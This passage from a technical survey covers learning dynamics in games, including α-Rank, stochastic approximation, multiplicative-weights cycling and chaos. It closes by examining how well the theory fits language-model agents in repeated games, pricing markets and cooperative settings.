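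Omidshafiei and colleagues used α-Rank to rank 56 versions of AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program, saved at different stages of training. The last version, from 99.4% of the way through training, came first with a score of 0.39, and a version from 93.9% came second with 0.22. More training didn't always improve a version's rank, since the version from 86.4% came fifth, ahead of those from 88.8%, 90.3% and 93.3%. In a simulated football game with ten agents, the researchers found many cycles in which each agent beats the next, and six agents had a positive score.

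α-Rank's scores do not predict how often replicator learners would use each action. One of the paper's examples is a biased version of rock-paper-scissors with a Nash equilibrium of 1/16 rock, 5/8 paper and 5/16 scissors. This is the equilibrium if, for example, paper beats rock by 0.5, rock beats scissors by 1 and scissors beats paper by 0.1. α-Rank gives each action a score of 1/3, because the action that beats it quickly replaces it. Replicator learners would keep cycling in this zero-sum game, but their long-run average play would match the equilibrium, with paper played 5/8 of the time.

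When there are several sink equilibria, the scores may also describe long-run behavior that takes too long to reach to matter. In the earlier game of matching pennies with passing, the formula gives the four-profile loop a total score of 8/9 and (pass, pass) a score of 1/9 as α grows. But even with α = 1, leaving either one requires a takeover with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²². Populations that started at (pass, pass) would almost certainly still be there after billions of mutations.

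The running time of α-Rank also grows quickly with the number of players. Omidshafiei and colleagues call the method tractable because its running time grows at most as the cube of the number of pure profiles, but each extra player multiplies that number by the number of agents that player can choose from. Six players with four agents each have 4,096 profiles, while ten players with ten agents each have 10 billion.

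Hakim and colleagues cite later machine learning work that uses this approach to rank and train game-playing agents. However, two sink equilibria with separate scores may belong to the same attractor, as in the earlier three-player counterexample.

### Forecasts from a known starting point

α-Rank gives the same scores wherever play starts. Hakim and colleagues instead treat a game as a map that takes a distribution of starting points and returns a probability for each sink equilibrium.

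If the starting points are pure profiles, they again use a random walk on the preference graph, but the probability of following each arrow is proportional to the gain of the player who switches. In matching pennies with passing, suppose play starts at (heads, pass). The matcher gains 1 by passing too, which leads to (pass, pass). The opponent gains 1 by switching to heads and 3 by switching to tails, both of which lead to the loop. The walk therefore ends at (pass, pass) with probability 1/5 and in the loop with probability 4/5. These probabilities are the same from the other three profiles where exactly one player passes. If all nine pure profiles are equally likely at the start, the walk ends at (pass, pass) with probability 1/9 + (4/9)(1/5) = 1/5, compared with its α-Rank score of 1/9.

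Ties make the calculation harder. A player who is indifferent between two actions drifts between them at random, which takes about 1/σ² steps of size σ. Hakim and colleagues therefore treat a tied arrow as infinitely less likely than a profitable one, but still possible. Their algorithm looks for *pseudosinks*, groups of profiles that only tied arrows leave. It computes the share of time the walk spends at each profile in the group, uses these shares to find where the walk is likely to leave, and replaces the group with a single node. It repeats this until no pseudosinks are left, then deletes the remaining tied arrows outside the sink equilibria and solves a set of linear equations for the final probabilities. The running time is at most proportional to the number of arrows raised to the power 4/3.

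In the earlier game of two firms that may adopt a new standard, the equilibrium where neither adopts is a pseudosink. Only tied arrows leave it, and they lead to profiles where the other firm gains by adopting. The algorithm therefore assigns probability 1 to both firms adopting, although reaching that outcome may take a long time.

Hakim and colleagues sampled mixed starting points and simulated a noisy replicator dynamic from each one. They ran random games with 2 to 12 players and 2 to 12 actions per player, up to the limit of what a laptop could handle. They stopped when the running estimate was within 1% of its final value. This checks that the estimate has settled, but it would not reveal an error that affected every simulation, such as stopping them all too early.

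Sampling avoids the grid's worst problem, because the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of dimensions. About 2,500 independent samples are enough to estimate any probability with a standard error of at most one percentage point. But sampling can miss rare outcomes that the grid always catches. If one starting point in 10,000 leads to a particular attractor, 2,500 samples will miss that attractor 78% of the time.

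## Noise, finite steps and memory

Most of the theorems so far describe smooth motion, in which every player knows exactly what each action would earn and adjusts continuously. Real learners play one round at a time, see a noisy sample of the payoffs, and jump to a new mix of actions. If the jumps shrink over time and the noise averages out, chain recurrence still describes where the learners can end up. But when the jumps stay the same size, play can drift in a direction that the smooth theory doesn't predict.

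### Noise as a source of small jumps

Mertikopoulos, Hsieh and Cevher (2022), in *A Unified Stochastic Approximation Framework for Learning in Games*, write many learning rules in one form. Each player keeps running totals Y, turns them into a mix (by softmax, for example), and updates them after round n:

Yₙ₊₁ = Yₙ + γₙ · [v(Xₙ) + Uₙ + bₙ].

Here Xₙ is the current mixed profile, v(Xₙ) lists each action's payoff against it, and γₙ is the step size. Uₙ is a random error with mean zero given everything that has happened so far, and bₙ is a systematic error.

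A player who sees only the payoff of the action it took can also use this form. It divides that payoff by the probability of choosing that action, and gives the other actions no credit. If an action is worth 1 and the player chooses it 10% of the time, the action gets a credit of 10 in one round out of ten, which averages to 1. However, Uₙ becomes very large for rare actions.

If round n counts as γₙ units of time, then over rounds whose steps add up to T, the payoffs move the totals about as far as the smooth dynamic would in time T, while the random errors partly cancel. For example, suppose γₙ = 1/n and each error has a standard deviation of 1. One unit of time starting at round 100 lasts until about round 272, and the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 0.08. For one unit of time starting at round 10,000, that standard deviation is 0.008. So the learner stays close to a smooth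 path for time T, ends up slightly off it, then stays close to another smooth path from there, and so on. This is an (ε, T)-chain whose jumps come from noise instead of from Bob, and ε shrinks towards zero as the steps do.

In *Asymptotic pseudotrajectories and chain recurrent flows, with applications*, Benaïm and Hirsch (1996) proved that if a process stays bounded and follows the smooth dynamic ever more closely over every fixed length of time, its limit set is connected and *internally chain transitive*. This means the set is compact and invariant and, for every ε and T, chains within the set lead from any of its points to any other. Equivalently, the dynamic restricted to the set has no attractor smaller than the set itself. Such a set always lies inside a single chain component.

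*Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (Benaïm, 1999) gives conditions under which noisy learners satisfy the theorem with probability one. The step sizes must shrink to zero but add up to infinity, so that learning never stalls. The noise must average zero given the past. If its variance is bounded, step sizes whose squares have a finite sum, such as 1/n, are sufficient.

The circle with dθ/dt = 1 − cos θ shows why the forecast has to allow for chains. Every undisturbed trajectory converges to θ = 0. With an added forward push of 1/t, which fades to zero but has an infinite total over time, the angle grows without limit and play circles forever. A lap takes roughly 140 time units around t = 1,000 and 1,400 around t = 100,000. Benaïm and Hirsch use an almost identical example. They also prove a partial converse of their theorem, which says that under mild conditions every connected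 internally chain transitive set is the limit set of some process whose errors die out, so no smaller forecast would be safe without further information about the errors.

The forecast can be sharper if we know how fast the errors shrink. Benaïm and Hirsch show that if the errors shrink exponentially, and faster than the dynamic can pull nearby trajectories together, the process ends up following one exact trajectory. On the circle, play would converge after all if the push faded exponentially.

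Steps shrink when a learner averages its whole history, because round n then changes the average by about 1/n. Fictitious play works this way. Its best replies switch abruptly, but Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2005), in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions*, extended the theorem to cover it. With steps of 1/n, the time elapsed after n rounds is about log n. Each lap of Shapley's game takes 9.9 times as many rounds as the last, so every lap takes the same elapsed time, log 9.9 or about 2.3 units.

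The theorem does not determine which internally chain transitive set play will approach, and this set can be an unstable fixed point, so narrowing it down takes separate arguments. Bervoets, Bravo and Faure (2018), in *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games*, study players who each choose a number, such as a price, and observe only their own payoffs. In each round, every player randomly tries a slightly higher or lower number, sees how its payoff changes, and adjusts its number in proportion. When the smooth version of this process has isolated stationary points, the players reach a stable Nash equilibrium with positive probability and never converge to an unstable one. Bervoets and colleagues could not show that play always converges in these games.

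### Conditions that deployed learners break

A deployed learner often keeps a fixed step size so that it can respond to changes, which breaks the theorem's first condition. Continued exploration breaks another. If a player always chooses at random 5% of the time, the others respond to its actual behaviour rather than the mix implied by its totals, so the systematic error bₙ never vanishes. The theorem may still hold for a different dynamic that includes the exploration. If exploration fades instead, the rarest actions become rarer and their payoff estimates noisier. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that the step size's decay exponent must then be more than twice that of the exploration rate. For example, if exploration fades like n^(−0.2), the steps must shrink faster than n^(−0.4).

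The totals must also stay bounded, and this fails in ordinary cases. Suppose a single player chooses a number x ≥ 0 and loses x. Under an exponential rule, its running total falls forever while x converges to 0, so the theorem does not apply even though the player learns the best choice. The same happens near a strict equilibrium, where the best action's lead keeps growing. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove boundedness when, outside some region in the interior of the strategy space, payoffs never push play further from a fixed central point. Zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action satisfy this condition, but games in which play ends on the boundary need other methods.

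### Multiplicative weights in matching pennies

In matching pennies, replicator dynamics starting at x = 0.6 and y = 0.5 cycle forever, and x stays between 0.4 and 0.6. Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate of η = 1 gives the following sequence. The last column shows the product that stays constant under replicator dynamics.

| Round | x (matcher plays heads) | y (opponent plays heads) | x(1 − x)y(1 − y) |
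|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.0600 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.401 | 0.0577 |
| 2 | 0.503 | 0.310 | 0.0535 |
| 3 | 0.321 | 0.308 | 0.0464 |
| 4 | 0.180 | 0.476 | 0.0368 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.766 | 0.0248 |
| 6 | 0.366 | 0.926 | 0.0160 |
| 7 | 0.760 | 0.955 | 0.0078 |
| 8 | 0.951 | 0.882 | 0.0048 |
| 9 | 0.989 | 0.552 | 0.0027 |

Before play has completed one lap, the matcher is playing heads 99% of the time. Play moves outwards, as a plot of log(x/(1 − x)) against log(y/(1 − y)) shows. In these coordinates, the smooth paths are closed convex curves, and each round of multiplicative weights is a straight step along the tangent to one of them. A tangent to a convex curve lies outside it, so every step lands on a larger loop.

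A smaller step size η slows the outward spiral but doesn't stop it. Near the centre, each lap is about e^(πη) times as wide as the last, an increase of 37% for η = 0.1 and 3% for η = 0.01. Each round lowers the logarithm of the product by at most 2η². If the steps shrink like 1/n, the sum of their squares is finite, so play settles onto a loop and keeps circling. If they shrink only like 1/√n, that sum is infinite and play approaches the boundary.

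The effect of finite steps can also outweigh other small effects. Suppose the players drift towards even mixes at rate μ, as in the earlier example. The smooth theory predicts that play spirals into the equilibrium for any positive μ, but with finite steps, play near the centre does so only if μ is greater than about η/2. An observer who knows the game and the learning rule but not μ and η cannot tell whether play will approach the equilibrium or move away from it.

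The outward drift is not peculiar to multiplicative weights. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that fixed-step gradient descent also reaches the boundary in two-action zero-sum games with a mixed equilibrium, because a quantity like the one above grows by at least a constant amount each round. For multiplicative weights, *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) shows that play in almost all zero-sum games fails to stay within a reasonable range of the equilibrium. The theorem has a technical condition that rock-paper-scissors doesn't meet. Its proof follows the volume of a cloud of starting points in the space of running totals. In matching pennies, each round multiplies the cloud's area by

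1 + 16η²·x(1 − x)y(1 − y),

whereas the smooth dynamic leaves the area unchanged. A cloud that keeps growing cannot stay in a bounded region, and small differences between starting totals grow with it.

### Chaos at large steps

Large steps can produce chaos even in games where the smooth dynamic always converges. Suppose two drivers each choose between two roads. Both lose 3 if they both take the first road, both lose 1 if they both take the second, and neither loses anything if they take different roads. This is a potential game. If both drivers start with the same probability x of taking the first road, their probabilities stay equal, and multiplicative weights with step size η adds η(1 − 4x) to log(x/(1 − x)) each round. The smooth version converges to x = 1/4. Multiplicative weights also converges to this point from nearby if η is below about 2.67.

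With η = 5, x goes from 0.1% to 12.7%, then 63%, then 0.09%, rising twice and then falling below where it began. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous rule on an interval with such a point has cycles of every length, and uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come very close together and separate again. The calculation therefore proves chaos, but only for drivers who start with identical probabilities. Drivers who start close to one of the two profiles in which they take different roads still converge to it.

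Changing the update rule can reverse the outward drift in zero-sum games. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) adds a trial step at the start of each round. If the game has a unique equilibrium, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the equilibrium to current play falls every round until play is close to the equilibrium, and play then converges.

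This kind of benefit depends on the step size and on accurate payoffs. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that extragradient and optimistic methods follow the same smooth dynamic as ordinary gradient learning when the steps shrink, so looking ahead helps less and less. They also cite work in which noise stops these methods from converging.

### Partial feedback

In *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability Under Regularized Learning in Games*, Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023) studied how regularized learners behave with noisy or partial feedback. Their most general result covers every finite game and every starting point. If the steps shrink fast enough relative to the noise, then with probability one the limit set is *resilient*, which means that for any deviation by a player, the set contains some profile at which that deviation doesn't raise that player's payoff.

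This guarantee is weak because a resilient set can consist entirely of inferior actions. Boone and Mertikopoulos give an example much like the earlier game with the inferior actions A′ and B′. Each deviation fails somewhere in the set, but a player could still do better at every point by choosing a deviation that works there.

Their second result is more useful to a forecaster. A product set of pure profiles is closed under better replies if and only if its span is stochastically stable and attracting. Play that starts close enough to such a span stays close and converges to it with probability as near to one as desired. The result covers both fixed and shrinking steps, and learners who see only their own payoffs. The proof has the gap described earlier for some nearby starting points, but the convergence rates hold for an open set of starting totals that favour the product set strongly enough.

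For multiplicative weights, the distance from the span is at most a constant times exp(−c·Σγₙ), where γₙ is the step size in round n. This bound shrinks exponentially in the number of rounds if the steps are fixed, but only as a negative power of n if they are 1/n. Learners with a squared penalty reach the span exactly after finitely many rounds.

Noise has little effect here because the better actions' lead grows faster than the accumulated error. If an outside action falls behind by 0.5 per round and each round adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, after 10,000 rounds it is 5,000 behind, while the accumulated error is typically around 100. The guarantee isn't certain because a run of unfavorable errors early on can still drive play away.

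In *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations*, Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014) found that a large, constant learning parameter speeds up convergence to strict equilibria even with noise, but regret falls fastest if the parameter shrinks like 1/√t. A learner tuned for low regret may therefore take longer to reach the set the theory predicts.

### Noise that never fades

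Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games*, study continuous-time FTRL with steep penalties and persistent random shocks to the running payoff totals. They prove that in any game, at any noise level, every player comes arbitrarily close to playing a single action within finite time, and does so again infinitely often, though the action may change. If play converges, its limit is a pure Nash equilibrium, so play never converges in a game without one.

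In matching pennies, noise pushes players towards the boundary of the strategy space. The smooth paths are convex curves in log-odds coordinates, so a random shock to the log-odds moves play outwards more than inwards on average. Finite steps spiral outwards because of the same geometry. Cauvin and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, and in harmonic games more generally, play leaves any region away from the boundary in finite expected time. The expected time to return from close to the boundary is infinite. But play doesn't settle on any part of the boundary, because no face smaller than the entire strategy space is stable. The players keep wandering between near-pure profiles.

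For games in general, the spans that stay stable under this noise are exactly the product sets closed under better replies, as in the theory without noise. In matching pennies, the only such set is the whole square, which is also what chain recurrence predicts. That prediction is still correct under noise, but it leaves out the tendency to drift towards the edges. Time averages can hide this tendency too, since Bravo and Mertikopoulos prove that with a decreasing learning parameter, average play in such zero-sum games converges to equilibrium at any noise level.

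These results depend on where the noise enters. Cauvin and colleagues compare their model with one in which players imitate one another and the shocks affect the mixes directly. With enough noise of that kind, every pure profile becomes stable in every game, including profiles that some player would gain by leaving. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the noise comes from measuring payoffs or from the way players copy behaviour, as well as how large it is.

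### Memory as part of the state

The theory requires a *state* that contains everything needed to determine what happens next. The current mixed profile is enough for the replicator dynamic, but not for many other learners. Mertikopoulos and colleagues give the example of a single player who chooses x between 0 and 1, earns x, and plays its running total cut off at 0 and 1. The player chooses x = 0 whether the total is 0 or −1, but x starts rising at once if the total is 0 and stays at 0 for one more unit of time if it is −1. Two learners can therefore behave identically now and differently later, and no dynamic on the strategy space alone can describe both.

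The remedy is to include the memory in the state and look for chain components and attractors in the larger space. If two players with ten actions each also keep a momentum term for every free probability, the state has 36 dimensions instead of 18, and a second stored term for each probability brings it to 54. Stored histories add even more dimensions. When two players with two actions each can condition on the last round, each needs a separate probability for each of the four possible outcomes, so the space grows from two dimensions to eight. With three rounds of memory, there are 64 histories and 128 dimensions. The grid methods described earlier soon become useless as the number of dimensions grows.

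Memory can also change which sets attract play. Suppose the players in matching pennies gradually forget, with their running totals decaying at a rate of 5% per unit of time. If they respond to each other's current mixes, all play spirals into the equilibrium. If each player instead responds to a simple opponent model, a running average of the other's play with a lag of 0.1 time units, the two models add two dimensions to the state. Play near the equilibrium then spirals outward, with each lap about 35% wider than the last. Forgetting keeps the totals bounded, so play ends up on a loop around the equilibrium. This loop replaces the equilibrium as the attractor, even though the game and the rule for turning totals into mixes are unchanged.

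Projecting the larger state onto the players' mixed strategies can still help describe what an observer would see. But a region that looks like a trap in the projection may not be one, because play can leave it for some values of the hidden memory. To prove that play cannot leave, an analyst has to check every memory state the learners could be in, or at least bound the memory's effect.

### Games that change

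Payoffs may drift while the players learn. If the drift dies out, the dynamic approaches a fixed one, and Benaïm and Hirsch show that their theorem still applies to any trajectory that stays bounded. If the drift continues, no single dynamic describes the long run, so we have to ask whether an attractor persists through each change.

A trapping region survives any sufficiently small change because of its margin. Suppose the old and new dynamics never differ in speed by more than δ, and the old dynamic's speed changes by at most L per unit of distance. Starting from the same point, the two dynamics are then at most

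δ·(e^(LT) − 1)/L

apart after time T. If this is less than the margin by which the region maps into its own interior, the new dynamic also has an attractor there. For dx/dt = x(1 − x), the region from 1/2 to 1 has a margin of 0.231 after one time unit, and L = 1, so the bound allows δ up to 0.13. Checking the edge directly gives a better answer. The speed at x = 1/2 is 0.25, so the region remains a trap for any δ below that.

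The attractor inside the region may change, though. In one of Mertikopoulos and colleagues' examples, two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first player minimises, and the second maximises,

x₁x₂ + ε[φ(x₂) − φ(x₁)], where φ(z) = 2z² − 4z⁴.

When ε = 0, gradient learners circle the centre at their starting distance. For small positive ε, they spiral outwards near the centre and inwards further away, so play approaches a loop with a radius of about 0.58. A tiny change to the payoffs therefore creates an attractor that contains no equilibrium. This attractor makes forecasting easier, since Mertikopoulos and colleagues found that ordinary and extragradient learners both approach it.

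A slow drift in payoffs can also destroy an attractor after a long period in which play appears unchanged. In the earlier coordination game, where players lose a point for choosing the same action, play might start at (0, 1), with the first player using the second action and the other player using the first. The first player then receives a slowly growing bonus g for using the first action. The profile remains a strict equilibrium as long as g is below 1, but play close to it becomes easier to dislodge. At g = 0.9, the first player prefers to switch as soon as the other's probability of the first action falls below 95%. Once g passes 1, play moves to (1, 0). It stays there even if the bonus is removed, because (1, 0) is also a strict equilibrium of the original game.

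When a player gains a new action, the old strategy space becomes a face of the new one. Replicator play that starts on this face stays there, so the old attractors remain invariant, but they may stop attracting play from outside the face. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies gets a third action with a guaranteed payoff. If the payoff is 0.5, the action beats the cycle's average of zero and spreads. If it is −2, the action is worse than any outcome of the original game and dies out. If it is −0.5, the action does worse than the cycle's average but better than the −1 from losing a round, so an arrow leads out of the old square and the square is no longer an attractor.

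A new player adds dimensions to the game and changes everybody's payoffs. The old trapping region can survive if the newcomer has little influence. If the original players stay inside the region whatever mixed strategy the newcomer uses, fixed or changing, then the region combined with the newcomer's entire strategy space is a trapping region of the larger game. This holds however the newcomer learns.

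## How far language-model agents and other AI learners fit the theory

To apply this theory to AI systems, an analyst has to identify a state, the payoffs and the rule that changes the state. These depend on how the systems adapt to one another. Training can change their weights while they interact. A language model with fixed weights can still adapt through its context window, the text it takes into account when it answers, or through notes it keeps between rounds. People can also replace a model or rewrite its prompt after seeing how well it did.

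| | Joint training | Context or stored notes | Selection by operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State** | every learner's weights and optimiser memory | the text and notes each model sees | which model and set-up each operator uses |
| **Payoffs** | training rewards | goals described in the prompt | profit or other results for the operator |
| **Rule** | the training algorithm | the model's output, plus the code that updates its context | people copying or buying what worked |
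| **Where the fit is poor** | very large state; training stops | no formula links payoffs to behaviour | few decisions; new options keep appearing |

### Joint training

Joint training is closest to the theory because somebody has written the learning rule down. In *Q-learning*, a standard method, each agent keeps a score for every action and moves it part of the way towards the latest reward. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(score/T), where T is its exploration rate. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, study the continuous-time version, which is the replicator dynamic plus a push towards an even mix that grows with T. Their agents sit on a network, and each plays the same two-player game with all its neighbours. If both players' payoff matrices are A and B, play converges to a single equilibrium whenever every agent has

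T > δ · ρ, where δ is the spectral norm of A + Bᵀ.

The number ρ is the spectral radius of the network. If every agent has the same number of neighbours, ρ equals that number. In a zero-sum game δ is zero, so any positive amount of exploration is enough, much as a slow drift towards even mixes is enough in matching pennies.

In the earlier coordination game, where players lose a point for choosing the same action, δ is 2. Two agents are therefore certain to converge if T is above 2, although any T above 0.5 is enough in this game. They converge to the even mix, where they choose the same action half the time. With very little exploration, almost every trajectory ends with the players choosing different actions. More exploration therefore narrows the forecast to a single point in this game, but it leaves the players with a worse outcome.

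The condition requires T above 398 when 200 agents all play this game with one another, but only T above 10 when each agent has five neighbours. Leonte and colleagues report simulations in which 200 agents on sparse networks converge. Sanders and colleagues had found that convergence becomes rare as players are added, but in their games each player's payoff depended on every other player.

In *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, D'Andrea and Light (2026) study games in which actions also change a shared state, such as the congestion on a road. They prove that under two common kinds of reinforcement learning, the long-run record of states and policies approaches a particular set, even if the policies never settle. In this set, no player in any state would gain on average by fixing one action for the current move if everyone then followed their current policies. The set extends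 coarse correlated equilibrium and can be just as broad. In one example, two agents decide whether to invest in a shared asset. The usual equilibrium concept allows three combinations of investment probabilities, while the new one allows a two-dimensional region.

They also prove that, conversely, every distribution in the set is the long-run record of some algorithm with low regret at each state and accurate estimates of how the current policies will perform. Those two properties alone therefore can't narrow the forecast any further. Chain components might narrow it, because they depend on the particular algorithm.

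These guarantees apply to learners that store separate numbers for each state or action. A large neural network uses the same weights in many situations, and many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Conley's original theorem also requires a compact space, but the space of possible weights isn't compact because the weights have no upper limit. After training stops, the model can adapt further only through its context or through changes its operators make.

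### Adaptation within a context window

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the simplest case with the formula

aₜ₊₁ = LLM(P(aₜ)).

A language model can run in a loop in which a template wraps its last output in instructions and the result becomes its next input. Depending on the prompt, the loop may contract towards one kind of text, oscillate or keep moving to new kinds of text. When two models interact, the state has to include each model's input and any notes it keeps. As with other learners that have memory, the probabilities of their next actions do not fully describe the state.

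Payoffs enter this process only as text. The model may favour an action that had a high payoff, but nothing in the update rule requires it to, so the theorems about the replicator dynamic and the preference graph don't guarantee anything about language models. Conley's theorem applies without payoffs but requires a deterministic, continuous rule, and language models usually sample their words from a probability distribution.

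A context window of fixed length can hold only finitely many texts, so play is a random walk over a finite but enormous set of states. Unless the software cuts off unlikely words, every possible next word has a nonzero probability. In principle, the walk could then get from almost any text to almost any other, and nearly all texts would belong to one recurrent group. *Detailed balance in large language model-driven agents* (2025) gives an example with a single model, GPT-5 nano, at a setting that makes its choices more random. The model produced 645 different words, and 630 of them could all lead to one another. The other 15 never served as a starting point, so the data could not show whether they led back. When nearly all states belong to one group, it is more useful to ask how long play stays in one region before leaving.

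### Agents that switch every round

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested four small open-weight models (Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5) with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair of agents played ten rounds of one of four two-action games, and the game was described in one of six ways, such as a business or team setting. In half of the 19,200 pairs, each agent could send a non-binding one-sentence message before every round.

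Without messages, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time. An agent choosing at random with fixed probabilities would switch at most 50% of the time on average. Qwen switched 94.4% of the time and Granite 91.7%. With messages, the overall rate fell to 18.9%.

In the game Harmony, action A always scores more than action B, so the preference graph has a single sink equilibrium, (A, A). Each player gets 5 points if both choose A and none if both choose B. Yet in 591 of the 600 Qwen pairs without messages, both agents switched actions after every round. In about 73% of these pairs, the agents alternated together between (A, A) and (B, B), so they averaged 2.5 points a round instead of 5. A learning rule that reinforced actions that had scored well would not keep returning to (B, B).

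We can sketch a rough Morse graph for these agents by using the last pair of actions as the state. It has two separate loops, one between (A, A) and (B, B) and the other between (A, B) and (B, A). A Qwen agent in Harmony fails to switch about once in 500 opportunities. If these failures were independent, a pair would stay on its loop for around 250 rounds before a failure moved it to the other loop. In an experiment much shorter than that, each loop would look like an attractor. But the games had only ten rounds, and Lorè and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a settled cycle from a transient.

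A habit of not repeating the last action would explain the pattern well. Qwen and Granite alternated in all four games, even though the payoffs differed between games. When the researchers replayed Qwen's decisions with the history held fixed, a real message from the partner lowered expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, but unrelated filler text lowered it by 7.4. When they removed one component of Qwen's internal activity during the Prisoner's Dilemma, switching rose from 6% to 70%, and the model alternated confidently instead of choosing at random. This suggests that alternation is Qwen's default and that messages interrupt it. The researchers did not run the decisive test, which would be to change how the prompt presents earlier rounds.

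A habit can still create an attractor when two models respond to each other, but the payoffs are then of little use for predicting where it will be. Messages reduced switching in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and description, and increased it in five. Where play became steadier, it mostly settled on (A, A).

### Pricing agents

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which sellers of identical goods repeatedly set prices. Each unit costs 0.10 to supply, and buyers will pay up to 0.36. The seller with the lowest price gets all the customers, and sellers who tie for the lowest price split them. The standard learning algorithms choose from 21 prices, spaced 0.013 apart.

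For two sellers on this grid, the preference graph of a single round has one sink equilibrium, in which both charge 0.113. Paths of undercutting lead down to it from higher prices. At 0.113, undercutting would mean selling at cost, and raising the price would lose every customer. Because this sink is a strict equilibrium, it is also the only minimal attractor of the replicator dynamic. Most standard learners ended up near it. When Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in all 28 ways, 25 of the pairings had prices of 0.126 or less after ten million periods.

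Language models behaved quite differently depending on the set-up. In one, Gemini 3 Flash saw up to 100 past periods, including its rival's prices, and set a price every period. When it played a copy of itself in five runs of 300 periods, the sellers kept about 85% of the gains from trade. In another, it saw only a summary of its own results and gave a probability for each price every 25 periods. In ten runs of 2,000 periods, prices fell almost to cost and consumers kept 95% of the gains.

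Further tests used a market with differentiated products and ran each version five times. Asking the agents for probabilities instead of a single price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved how far prices rose above the competitive level. So the information an agent receives can determine which region play reaches, even when the model and the payoffs are the same. An attractor of the one-round game does not account for the high prices because the agents' strategies can respond to earlier rounds.

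When the researchers mixed these set-ups, they saw a pattern they call *anchor-and-harvest*. One seller holds a high price or keeps returning to it, and the other takes customers by charging slightly less. In one run, a price-naming agent charged 0.36 throughout the last 100 periods. Its rival, which gave probabilities every period and could see prices, matched it two-thirds of the time and otherwise charged one step less. The rival earned 66% of the profit. If the first agent had charged 0.347 and the rival's behaviour had stayed the same, the first agent's profit would have risen from about 33% to 79% of the monopoly level. When the rival could not see prices, the market cycled repeatedly at an average price of 0.26.

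Bichler and colleagues describe recurring patterns like these as attractors of the combined system, and explicitly don't claim that they are equilibria. The evidence for calling them attractors is thin. The researchers ran each mixed market only once, for 300 periods, and didn't disturb play to see whether the pattern returned. Against a fast learner called coin betting, the price-naming agent kept its price high for about 200 periods and then stopped, and both prices fell to around 0.19. Some of the other high-price regimes may also be long transients. The fall towards cost in the ten longer runs is better evidence of an attractor, though those runs all used the same starting procedure and the same model.

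A tendency of the model can't fully explain the high prices, because changing the information moved Gemini to low ones. High prices also appeared with a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, although a different agent got most of the profit.

For the set-up that settled near cost, the researchers also found a seven-parameter formula that imitates the model. It keeps much of the previous price distribution, gives more weight to recently profitable prices and rarely tries higher ones. When it replaced the model in simulations, its final prices were off by 0.020 on average, compared with at least 0.033 for the alternatives. Such a formula provides the explicit learning rule that the theory needs, but it stores two scores for each of 21 prices, so two sellers need at least 84 dimensions, far too many for a grid.

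### Cooperation that the prompt describes

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, report that agents based on Gemini Pro cooperate instead of converging to Nash equilibrium, but this depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise only the current round's profit went to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise total profit over many rounds changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on where they started. In the cooperative version of a resource-sharing game, the researchers told the agents that everyone would gain by bidding less, and instructed them to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish high ones.

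In another game, two firms choose quantities x₁ and x₂, and firm i earns xᵢ(15 − x₁ − x₂). At the Nash equilibrium, both produce 5 and earn 25. If both produce 3.75, each earns about 28.1. The agents started at 5, and one cut its output to 4 in the second round. By the fifth round both were at 3.75. In round nine of ten, one agent raised its output to 4.5, and in the final round an agent played its best reply to 4.5, which is 5.25.

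Cooperation in this game was therefore temporary, at least when the agents knew the last round was coming. The researchers also ran one test of its stability. They made the opponent produce 5.625 in round six, and the agent responded with 5. When they then cut the opponent's output to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. Testing for an attractor requires this kind of disturbance, but the researchers also imposed the opponent's cut in output, so it is unknown whether two agents choosing freely would have recovered.

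Yao and colleagues explain the behaviour with a formula in which each agent puts some weight on the other's payoff and some on keeping their actions similar. Each round provides only one action for estimating both weights, so the formula can fit many different sequences of actions. There were few trials and the prompt described the cooperative strategy, so the results mainly show that the model can follow such instructions and react sensibly to a partner.

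### The argument that reasoning agents reach equilibrium

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that agents which reason about one another will end up close to equilibrium without special training. A strategy here is a complete plan for what to do after every possible history. The argument has three steps:

1. Each agent starts with beliefs that give some probability to what the others will actually do, and updates them by Bayes' rule. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then implies that its forecasts become accurate along the path that play actually takes.
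2. The agent draws one hypothesis about the others from its beliefs and plays a best reply to it. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected loss compared with the best plan is at most the probability that two such draws would differ. If one hypothesis has probability 95% and another 5%, the bound is 0.095. The loss vanishes once almost all the probability is on hypotheses that pose the same decision problem.
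3. Agents with accurate forecasts who play almost the best replies to them are, from some time on, close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game.

Kang argues that a forecast can hold even when the opponent keeps learning, because the opponent's way of learning is part of its plan. If the plan is fixed at the start, an agent can learn to predict it, including the changes in behaviour it produces.

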